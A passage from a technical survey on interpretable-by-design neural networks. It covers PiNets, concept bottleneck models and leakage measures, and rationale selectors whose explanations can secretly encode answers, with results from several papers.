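
Choosing the best threshold requires the correct maps for the test images, which a user would rarely have, so the comparison without a threshold is probably closer to ordinary use. The results do not show that PiNets find triangles better than a good post-hoc method. The advantage of PiNets is that their maps, though they look similar to the post-hoc ones, were used to calculate the output.

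The crude decoder gives the most important result for the theory. Its coefficients came before the answer and the sum was exact, but the maps were poor. Lobet and Chiaromonte conclude that a network doesn't need meaningful explanations to predict well. A user who knows only that a network is a PiNet therefore knows that the network used its map, but not that the map shows anything meaningful.

### Flood maps from three numbers

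A second test, on satellite images of floods, compared a PiNet with a segmentation network, SegNet, rather than with Grad-CAM. SegNet learned from hand-drawn maps that label each pixel as water, no water or invalid. The PiNet's only labels were three numbers per image, the count of pixels in each class. Both used the same pretrained encoder with fixed weights and the same type of decoder.

For each pixel, the PiNet estimates the probability of each class, and it predicts the flooded area by adding up the water probabilities. It doesn't multiply them by the image, so the map of water probabilities itself adds up to the answer. Lobet and Chiaromonte use this task to illustrate that PiNets can produce better explanations when the training target contains more information than a yes or no.

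Very different maps can give the same pixel count. Suppose 30 of an image's 100 pixels are flooded. A map with a water probability of 0.3 everywhere predicts the area perfectly but doesn't show where the water is. Its intersection over union with the true map, the overlap between the two divided by the total area they cover, is 9/51, or about 0.18, where a correct map scores 1. For a single image, both maps have the same loss. A PiNet can still learn where the water is, because the same decoder has to fit the counts for many different images, and using each pixel's surroundings is a natural way to do so. Whether it does depends on the data and the architecture, not on immediate precedence.

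### What the coefficients can hide

An extreme PiNet for ToyShapes could have an encoder that detects, in some unreadable way, whether the image contains a triangle. The decoder then sets every coefficient to 1 if it does and to 0 if it doesn't. With a suitable negative constant, the sum is positive only for images with triangles.

This network satisfies the definition of alignment. The coefficients come before the answer, a simple sum combines them with unambiguous features, and setting them to zero by hand removes the answer "triangle". But a user learns nothing from the map except the answer. Debot and Marra's warning about readable last steps applies here too.

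Immediate precedence rules out an explanation that had no part in the answer, which FLINT cannot do. But it moves the unreadable part of the model from the features to the coefficients. A PiNet's map shows how much each pixel added to the score, but not why the network gave the pixel that coefficient. It may highlight a triangle without showing whether the network detected three corners, three straight edges or the absence of curves.

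The guarantee is more useful when developers can check the coefficients against something. Training on the 25 correct maps in ToyShapes changed the explanation and the calculation together, because both use the same numbers. Training FLINT's interpreter on correct maps might improve its attributes while the classifier kept using other evidence. Lobet and Chiaromonte note the risk that a developer with conflicting interests could also train the explanations to look a certain way.

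### Pixels or learned concepts

SENN and PiNets differ most over what the sum should contain. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prefer concepts for images, because pixel-based explanations are often noisy and sensitive to changes that nobody can see. A doctor looking at a tumour thinks about its texture and outline rather than single pixels.

Lobet and Chiaromonte avoid learned concepts because two people looking at the same examples may name a concept differently, so the explanation depends on the reader. A pixel, by contrast, has a fixed position and brightness. Lobet and Chiaromonte also find it odd to combine learned concepts with coefficients that change for every input. If the concepts were unambiguous, an ordinary weighted sum of them would already be readable, and the coefficients wouldn't need to change.

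Pixels have their own disadvantage, because a pixel's contribution depends on how the file stores brightness. If black is 0 and white is 1, a dark pixel with a value of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.8 contributes 0.08. If the scale is reversed, the same pixel has a value of 0.9 and, with the same coefficient, contributes 0.72. Adding up the coefficients alone avoids this, but in ToyShapes it made the quality of the maps less consistent.

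The choice is easier for tables of data, where each column already has a name. Quinn and colleagues applied SENN to 25 datasets on microbes, according to *Interpretability and Explainability*. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* describes a deep network that generates a separate linear model for each row and is about as accurate as leading classifiers. In *NIMO*, Xu, Negri and Roth (2026) also start from the clear effects that regression coefficients provide, and try to add the flexibility of a neural network. A feature such as a patient's age or blood pressure has a clear meaning, though its coefficient can still change with the patient's data. For images, a designer who wants readable features larger than a pixel has to get their meanings elsewhere, most directly from human labels.

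## Concept bottleneck models: named concepts that carry the prediction

A *concept bottleneck model* takes the meanings of its features from human labels. It first predicts a list of named properties, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the answer from that list alone. Early models of this kind fell behind ordinary networks in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that a modern network can take this form and stay competitive. The designer resizes one layer so that it has one unit for each concept, and adds a loss that compares each unit with its label:

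c = g(x), y = f(c)

In a concept bottleneck model, g turns the image into concept values, and f turns those values into an answer. Because f receives only the concept values, two photographs with the same values always get the same answer. The weights of f are also the same for every image, whereas a self-explaining network's coefficients change with the input.

### Three ways to train the model

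Each training example needs an image, the correct answer and a label for every concept. The concept loss measures errors in the predicted concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining it with the task loss.

- **Independent.** g learns to predict the concepts from images, while f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. f receives g's predictions only after training.
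- **Sequential.** g trains first, and f then trains on g's predictions. If g often reports a red belly on reddish-brown birds, f can learn to give that value less weight.
- **Joint.** Both train together to minimise task loss + λ × concept loss. The task loss can now change the concept values as well.

With λ near zero, joint training produces an ordinary network whose concept units may mean nothing. With a very large λ, it resembles sequential training.

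### Birds and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts, and on 36,369 knee X-rays. For the X-rays, the model predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts graded by radiologists, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The concept labels for the birds came from crowdworkers and were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow received it.

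The next table gives root mean square errors for the X-rays, in grades for the answer and in standard deviations for the concepts. The ordinary network's concept errors come from linear probes fitted after training.

| Model | X-ray grade error | Bird species error | X-ray concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
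| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |
| Ordinary network with a concept loss | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, joint training lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and the other two methods lowered it by more than six.

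The model in the last row is a weak design, so correcting a concept can't change its answer. It was also the most accurate model on birds, 3.7 points ahead of the joint bottleneck.

In another test, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of scene, such as a forest path. They then shuffled the scenes in the test set. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of these images, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Several species share each concept, so each concept appears against several backgrounds in training. This makes the background less useful for predicting the concept than for predicting the species. Koh and colleagues don't expect the same benefit from an arbitrary set of concepts.

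### Correcting concepts by hand

The design's main attraction is that an expert can correct a concept and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their stored labels, rather than asking radiologists or birdwatchers to correct them.

On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, probably because its f had trained on true labels. But a joint model with a low λ of 0.01 got slightly worse, even though every correction was true.

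Accuracy before correction doesn't reliably predict how much corrections will help. When Koh and colleagues replaced f's three layers with a single weighted sum, accuracy before correction was similar but the corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why.

Corrections to the bird models are less straightforward because, in the sequential and joint versions, f receives an unbounded score for each concept, so no particular score means a definite "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". They corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and accuracy improved substantially after they had corrected several groups. A joint model that gave f probabilities instead of scores had a higher initial error (22.4%), but corrections worked better on it.

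The bird results are also optimistic because the corrections used the majority labels, which describe the species rather than the bird in the photograph. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the true bird concepts alone, and it identified the species every time, so a full set of corrections practically reveals the species.

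### A correct concept that carries too much

*Leakage* can explain why a true correction makes a model worse. Suppose two equally common species, A and B, both have red wings. A model's value for "red wing" is 0.9 for every A and 0.8 for every B. Both values read as "yes", and "yes" is right in both cases, so the concept accuracy is 100%. The output layer computes

score = 20 × (red wing − 0.85)

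and answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative.

| True species | Value of "red wing" | Score | Answer | Score with "red wing" set to 1 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +1 | A | +3 | A |
| B | 0.8 | −1 | B | +3 | A |

Without correction, the model always identifies the species correctly. Red wings cannot distinguish the species, but the model uses the gap between 0.9 and 0.8, which a reader would probably take for a small difference in confidence. If an expert confirms that a B has red wings and sets the value to 1, the model's answer becomes wrong.

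Joint training strongly favors such a gap. Lowering B's value from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the usual concept loss for that bird by about 0.12. With λ = 0.01, which Koh and colleagues used for their joint bird model, this adds only 0.0012 to the total loss, while separating the species lowers the task loss from 0.69 to 0.31.

Leakage also occurs when the task loss has no influence on the concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to predict the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" on a set of handwritten digits that contained no 4s or 5s. They then trained a second network to decide from the two predicted values whether a digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every image, so they should have been useless for this task. The model was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

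A concept's value depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 9 might get a higher value for "is a 4" than a 0 does, even though both values are low. The values therefore preserve some information about the digit's shape, which the second network can use.

In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concept labels for only two of the numbers. When those two have the same sign, they determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third, so predictions based only on the two true labels can be at most 75% accurate. Jointly trained models exceeded 90% because their two concept values also carried information about the third number.

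### Measuring leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains beyond the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. In the red-wing example this is 100% − 50%, or 50 points. Parisini and colleagues use a finer measure, the *concepts-task leakage* score (CTL), which they calculate for each concept and then average:

CTL = (I(predicted concept; answer) − I(true concept; answer)) / H(answer)

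H is the uncertainty about the answer, and I, the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty a concept removes. Negative scores count as zero. With two equally common species, H is 1 bit. If the predicted value of "red wing" removes all of that uncertainty and its true label removes none, the CTL is 1, the maximum. A companion score measures how much extra information the concepts carry about one another.

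These scores can reveal differences between models that accuracy doesn't show. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both had essentially perfect concept and task accuracy on pictures of coloured shapes. When they supplied the true concepts, one model did as well as its last step allowed, while the other fell 67 points short. The second model also had clearly higher leakage scores. Across a range of models, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall was 0.72 on birds and 0.49 on skin lesions. CTL is therefore useful, but it doesn't replace testing the corrections directly.

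A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. The ECBM's score is lower because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the concept loss. This loss trains each unit to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss. This also leaves the percentile method without a firm basis, since no single value corresponds to "yes" if a unit's value depends on more than the concept.

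### What rounding removes and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches f. In the red-wing example, both species then have the value 1, the CTL falls to zero, and the model can only guess between them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same effect on two artificial datasets whose concepts are unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was high with unrounded values and close to 50% with rounded ones.

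But the information that rounding removes may be valid evidence. For example, species A and B may have different beaks, and if nobody labelled the beak, the gap between 0.9 and 0.8 may reflect that difference. Rounding then ensures that the concept represents only what its name says, but it makes the classifier less accurate. To estimate how much accuracy could be lost, Parisini and colleagues removed a significant fraction of the concepts and trained a classifier on the true values of the rest. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 83.6% on birds and from 99.9% to 84.0% on skin lesions.

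Rounding also removes useful information about uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. And it blocks the ordinary gradient, because a small change in a concept's value usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The task loss then can't easily train g, so rounded models usually learn their concepts separately.

Parisini and colleagues consider models with rounded concepts and independent training to be free of leakage by construction. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious. They made meaningless yes-or-no concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of possible images and used them to predict whether a digit was odd or even.

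| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with unrounded predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The two groups' findings are compatible, because Parisini and colleagues count only information beyond what the true label contains. With enough yes-or-no values, even true labels can together identify much of the image, so high accuracy from rounded concepts doesn't show that the concepts are good reasons for the answer.

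Almudévar and colleagues propose a less drastic remedy, which keeps the concept values continuous but adds a loss that pulls each one towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. The loss then increases if the red-wing value varies among birds with red wings, and an expert who wants to mark the concept as present can enter +3. Like other loss penalties, though, it doesn't guarantee that the values will be close to their targets on new images.

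### Why designers add a side channel

Parisini and colleagues advise first checking whether any classifier can predict accurately from the true concepts. If none can, and no more labels are available, they conclude that the data are unsuitable for a concept-based approach. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*) objects that this test would rule out most real tasks, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance.

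Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiment used only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A *hybrid* model, which also gave f 500 unlabelled values from the image, identified 73.3%. The extra 26 points almost certainly came from information outside the 22 concepts, because the two models predicted those concepts about equally well. A reader looking only at the named values would therefore have found both models equally good.

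Ideally, the unlabelled values would supply only what the concepts lack. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this by adding one unlabelled unit to their model that was missing the third number. The unit did not reliably learn that number and sometimes carried information about the two labelled concepts instead. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side channel prevents clean corrections, because it may carry its own version of the concept the expert is trying to change.

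A side channel can also be part of the concepts themselves. A *concept embedding model* gives each concept two long lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability. These lists can hold much more than a yes or no. According to Parisini and colleagues, removing up to 90% of the bird concepts leaves the accuracy of such models essentially unchanged. It is hard to see how the named concepts could be doing most of the work in a model that hardly misses them. (The language model Steerling-8B, discussed later, combines a concept layer with a side channel too.)

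### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Debot and Marra call their measure of reliance on a side channel, introduced earlier, the *Sidechannel Independence Score* (SIS). Let c be the concepts, r the side channel and r₀ a fixed replacement for r, such as its average over the training data. Then

SIS = the share of inputs for which f(c, r) and f(c, r₀) give the same answer

If turning off the side channel changes the answers for 250 of 1,000 images, the SIS is 75%. Debot and Marra also give a formula for the error from using a finite test set. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of about 4.3 points for 1,000 images, rather than the 2 points in their worked example.

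They also turn the comparison into a training penalty:

task loss + α × concept loss + β × distance between the two predictions

Suppose the model normally gives a face a 90% probability of being young, but 60% with the side channel off. One possible distance is the difference, 0.3. Training can reduce it by making better use of the concepts or by relying less on the side channel. A larger β makes the two predictions more similar but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The penalty is stricter than the SIS, which would count this face as independent of the side channel because the model predicts "young" either way.

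Debot and Marra compared five designs. In the table, "values" means numbers without human labels.

| Design | What the side channel carries | How the model computes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concept residual model (CRM) | A list of values | Neural network |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | Two lists of values for each concept | Neural network |
| Linear residual model (LRM) | A list of values | Weighted sum |
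| Deep concept reasoner (DCR) | A logical rule for this input | Applies the rule to the concepts |
| Concept memory reasoner (CMR) | A choice from a set of learned rules | Applies the chosen rule to the concepts |

The last three have a readable final step, but an unreadable network still chooses the rule or supplies some of the values in the sum. A DCR might explain an answer with "yes, if concepts 1 to 5 are all present". The reader doesn't know why the network chose this rule over one that uses only two of the concepts, or over the rule "always yes", which would have given the same answer.

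### Accuracy traded for independence

One of the two datasets was CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The models had to predict from concepts such as hair colour and make-up whether a person was labelled male, young or attractive. These concepts are not sufficient for the tasks. Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS values, and the penalty raised those values substantially.

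For the LRM, the most accurate version with the penalty reached 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unlabelled values, whereas with it the largest weights belonged to recognisable concepts, such as grey hair. The loss of 0.19 points is small given how much more readable the sum became, but it comes from the most accurate penalised version, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the model would lose by giving up the side channel entirely.

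Debot and Marra also tried methods that encourage a model to use its concepts. One, adapted from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly sets the side channel to zero during training. It raised the SIS only as far as it could without reducing accuracy. The penalty raised the SIS more and made models more responsive to corrections.

In the other dataset, MNIST-Addition, the task is to predict the sum of two handwritten digits from their images. The concepts are the digits, so they contain everything the task requires. Even flexible models relied on the side channel when trained only for accuracy. With the penalty, the CRM and CEM learned to avoid it and remained accurate.

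The LRM, DCR and CMR could not do this. They were either accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. The reason is easiest to see in the LRM. To recognise a sum of 1, its weighted sum must be above some threshold t for the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), and no higher than t for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Call the weights for a first digit of 0 or 1 a₀ and a₁, and those for the second digit b₀ and b₁. The first two pairs require

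a₀ + b₁ > t and a₁ + b₀ > t

so the four weights must add up to more than 2t. But the other two pairs require

a₀ + b₀ ≤ t and a₁ + b₁ ≤ t

so the same four weights can add up to at most 2t. No choice of weights satisfies both. The side channel gets around this by supplying ready-made combinations, such as "the first digit is 0 and the second is 1".

The CMR can in principle express such combinations with several rules, but it failed to learn them. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from decision trees, it became almost perfectly accurate and almost independent of the side channel. This fits Barbiero and colleagues' view that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design, at least when the concepts are complete. On CelebA, a better final step can't supply information that the concepts lack.

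### What the SIS misses

The SIS measures dependence on the side channel, not whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. The red-wing model has no side channel, so its SIS is 100%, even though all its success comes from leakage. Debot and Marra avoid this problem in their experiments by rounding the concepts and preventing the task loss from changing them. Someone testing a model with unrounded concepts would need a leakage measure too.

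The SIS can also be high when one answer is very common. If a model answers "no" for 95 of 100 images, and always answers "no" with the side channel off, its SIS is 95%. But the concepts don't help it find the five exceptions, which may be the cases that matter most. Debot and Marra used a modified version of the score on MNIST-Addition because the dataset's answers are so unbalanced.

### Corrections when the concepts are incomplete

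Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be *benign*, meaning that a model can use information outside its concepts and still respond well to corrections. The extra information must cover what the concepts lack, and each concept's own information must stay in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the task error after setting every concept to its true value.

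The hybrid bird model trained this way responded better to corrections than the independent model did. It also used concepts in a similar way to the independent model. Of the five largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, about as many as two independent models share with each other. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that if the choice is between two partial explanations, there is little reason to prefer the less accurate model.

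This is a good reason to use such a model but a weaker reason to trust its explanations. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still rely heavily on its side channel. The five largest weights may belong to concepts while 500 smaller contributions determine which of several similar species the model predicts.

Corrections are less dependable than this experiment suggests. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that setting concepts to their true values can do arbitrarily large harm even when Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions hold as closely as one likes. A correction changes the concept but leaves the side channel unchanged, and f may never have been trained on that combination.

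They also note that an expert will rarely check every concept. They trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average task loss at any intermediate stage was higher than before the first correction.

With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average task loss, but 91.2% of the correction orders were harmful at some point. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst harm along an order from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. These harms are small averages over many images, and a real expert would probably choose which concepts to check rather than take them at random. Still, with either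 loss, a user can't assume that each accurate correction will improve the answer.

If a radiologist corrects the model's value for "bone spur" and the predicted severity changes, the prediction depends on that value, even if the correction makes the prediction worse. But the value may encode information beyond the named concept, as "red wing" did, and much of the prediction may come from a side channel that the radiologist can't read.

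## Rationale selectors and neural module networks: components that carry the prediction but mislead

A concept bottleneck model needs human labels for its concepts. A *rationale selector* doesn't, because its readable component consists of words from the input, whose meanings people already know. A selector network picks a few words from a text, and a predictor network computes the answer from those words alone. A *neural module network* answers each question by running a short, readable program with named steps. Both are strong designs, since their readable parts feed into the output, but those parts may not mean what they appear to mean.

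### Choosing the words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained the selector and the predictor together. Nobody had marked the important words in the training texts, so the loss had to describe a good selection, or *rationale*. It should be short, consist of phrases, and be enough to predict the answer. For a beer review with a known rating, the loss is

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × selected words + λ₂ × switches

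A switch is a place where a selected word stands next to an unselected one. If the whole review is "the beer has a lovely amber colour", selecting "lovely amber colour" creates one switch, while selecting "beer", "a" and "amber", also three words, creates six. Lei and colleagues usually set λ₂, the penalty per switch, to twice λ₁, the penalty per word, so the total penalty is 5λ₁ for the phrase and 15λ₁ for the scattered words.

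The selector either keeps a word or drops it, so the loss has no useful gradient, as with rounded concepts. The selector therefore gives each word a probability of being kept and is trained by reinforcement learning, like the verbaliser of a natural language autoencoder.

The reviews came with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For about 1,000 of them, annotators had marked which sentences discussed which aspect. The selector kept 7% to 14% of the words, and 80% to 96% of these came from sentences about the right aspect, compared with 65% to 88% of words chosen by attention weights. When Lei and colleagues trained a model to predict all the ratings, its error was close to that of a network that read the full text. These are good results, but the comparison with the annotations counts any word in the right sentence as correct, including "the".

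### FRESH: separate training

Joint training is also unreliable. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) repeated it from five random starting points on sentences from film reviews. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. Unless they fixed the length of the rationale, the selector also tended to pick either the whole text or nothing.

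Their alternative, FRESH, trains the parts one after another:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts, and use its attention weights or gradients to score the importance of each word.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage, and discard the rest.
3. Train a new classifier on the kept text alone.

The table gives the average F1 score for the best version of each method. The rationales contain 10% to 30% of each text.

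| Task | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news articles | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Findings of clinical trials | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The importance scores in step 1 may be unfaithful to the classifier that produced them. Jain and colleagues still call the rationales "faithful by construction", because the final classifier receives no other text. They concede that the method doesn't readily show why it selected a particular rationale, or how the final classifier uses it.

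They also asked crowdworkers to classify 100 texts per task from the rationales. On film reviews, people were right 92% of the time with continuous passages from FRESH and 84% with random passages of the same length. On reading-comprehension questions, the figures were 69% and 65%, compared with 87% for rationales that people had chosen. With 100 texts, a four-point gap could easily be chance. So there is little evidence that FRESH's selections helped people more than random ones did on this task, although the final classifier did almost as well with FRESH's selections as with the full text.

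### A code made of "the" and "a"

Suppose we have 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and every review contains both "the" and "a". A selector reads each review in full and classifies it correctly, using weights that nobody can interpret. It then selects "the" if the review is positive and "a" if it is negative. The predictor learns that "the" means positive and "a" means negative, so it gets all 1,000 reviews right, but the explanation users see for a positive prediction is just the word "the".

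This component passes the removal and intervention tests. Hiding the selected word leaves the predictor with no input, and swapping "the" for "a" flips the answer. The fault appears only when we edit the review. If we change "lovely" to "awful", "the" is still there, but the selector now picks "a" and the answer changes. So the answer depended on "lovely", a word that the predictor never received.

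*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual guarantee of this design as a "certification of exclusion", which means that unselected input cannot contribute to the prediction. The example shows that this holds for the predictor but not for the whole system, because the selector reads the whole input. The selector's choice of word can carry information that the word itself doesn't, much as a concept's value can carry information that its name doesn't describe. The architecture ensures that the predictor computes the answer from the selected words, but not that those words are reasons for the answer.

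The penalties make the problem worse by favoring shorter rationales. Lei and colleagues give "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as an example of a good rationale. The loss penalizes it for six words and two switches, but penalizes "the" in the middle of a review for only one word and two switches. If both lead to the right rating, the loss is lower for "the".

FRESH removes this incentive because it fixes its importance scores before the final classifier starts training. But if the scores happened to be high for different filler words in positive and negative reviews, the final classifier could still learn to tell the reviews apart by those words.

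Real selectors sometimes behave this way. Liu and colleagues show a selector, trained together with its predictor, that picked a full stop as its rationale for a positive rating of a beer's appearance. They say they cherry-picked this case, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

They also trained a predictor on a random tenth of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, but a predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little sentiment. The high accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, so the first predictor had probably memorised its training examples rather than learned a general code. Memorisation still matters for joint training, because if the predictor can fit meaningless words, the selector gets little training signal to choose better ones.

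### One pixel for a digit

The clearest demonstration of encoding uses images and comes from *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies L2X and INVASE, which train a selector and a predictor together and can select words, pixels or table columns. It proves that if the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features never selects more than one per input. The selector can indicate each class by selecting a different feature, and an image of a digit has 784 pixels for only ten classes. When the input leaves the class uncertain, the selector can use combinations of features to encode class probabilities.

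Jethani and colleagues then limited L2X to selecting one pixel per handwritten digit. Its predictor was right 96.0% of the time, although the selected pixels were often part of the black background.

To detect such codes, they proposed EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on inputs with each feature kept or hidden by a virtual coin flip, so the pattern of hidden features carries no information about the answer. In the review example, "the" would appear equally often in the positive and negative reviews used to train EVAL-X, so EVAL-X could not predict the sentiment from that word alone. If a selector's rationales work for its own predictor but not for EVAL-X, the selector is probably encoding the answer.

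Jethani and colleagues used the same idea to build REAL-X, a better selector whose predictor also trains on random masks. The selector must then find features useful to a predictor that hasn't adapted to its choices. BASE-X, a control, is optimised the same way except that its selector and predictor train together. The table gives accuracy on digits.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
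|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so L2X's accuracy fell almost to chance. Nobody could read most digits from a single pixel, though the score could also be lower because EVAL-X trained on half-covered images, which are very unlike images with one visible pixel. The comparison with BASE-X is the most informative because it suggests that most of REAL-X's advantage comes from separate training. REAL-X also lost seven points, perhaps because its selector had adapted to quirks of its own predictor.

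The results were similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, which is close to chance because about half the images were in each class. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the others' were between 2.29 and 3.57. Human ratings are generally poor evidence of faithfulness, but radiologists are well placed to judge whether a region contains diagnostic information.

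### Features that decide which other features matter

Some codes are harder to notice because the selected features are relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, may determine which scan is useful: a heart scan if troponin is abnormal, and a chest X-ray if it is normal. A selector can pass only the useful scan to the predictor, which can then infer the troponin result from which scan it received, while the explanation omits troponin.

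On three artificial datasets with a switch of this kind, the jointly trained methods selected the switch variable in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X selected it every time.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition that covers both kinds of code. An explanation is *encoding* if the fact that certain features were selected says something about the answer that their values don't:

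P(answer | values, selection) ≠ P(answer | values)

In one of their examples, *a*, *b* and *c* are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The answer has a 90% chance of matching *a* when *c* is 1, and of matching *b* when *c* is 0. A selector shows *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* otherwise. The answer is 1 in 70% of all cases where *a* is 1, but in 90% of those where the selector also shows *a*. The extra 20 percentage points come from *c*, which the explanation leaves out.

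Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score can't be encoding. But explanations usually have to be short, and a short one may not be able to reach that score. EVAL-X can then rank an encoding explanation above one that doesn't encode. They tested this on images made of four patches, where a colour in one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, "dog" or "cat". REAL-X was designed to prevent encoding, but it encoded when they limited it to one patch. In every image, it picked the relevant animal and left out the colour, though the label depended on both.

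The paper's own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X for the information in the selection itself. EVAL-X scored the hidden-colour explanation at −0.41 and an explanation that always showed the same patch at −0.61, where higher is better. STRIPE-X reversed the order, with scores of −0.87 and −0.61. Always choosing the same patch conveys no information through the choice, but the patch is often irrelevant. The practical solution is to allow two patches, so that the selector can show both the colour and the animal.

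EVAL-X can also give a good score to words selected without regard to how the classifier reached its verdict. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) took a classifier's verdict on a film review and selected the ten words in the review that were most typical of that verdict in the training data. Given only these words, EVAL-X was still right 83.7% of the time, against 92.5% for the classifier, a small enough drop to pass their test for encoding. With 100 words the gap almost disappeared. EVAL-X measures whether the selected words are evidence for the answer, and a word such as "dreadful" may be good evidence even if it played no part in the classifier's decision.

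### Recent attempts to prevent encoding

Researchers have tried many changes to the training. One early method, 3PLAYER, adds a predictor that reads only the unselected words. This can reveal a two-word code, because a selector that uses one leaves all the real evidence among the unselected words. According to *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), meaningless rationales remain a problem when selectors use pretrained language models.

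Liu and colleagues add an attacker, which selects words from a review that make the predictor give the wrong answer. With the two-word code, the attacker would pick "a" from a positive review. They then train the predictor to answer "50% positive" when it receives the attacker's words, so "a" stops working as a signal. They report better results than other recent methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets.

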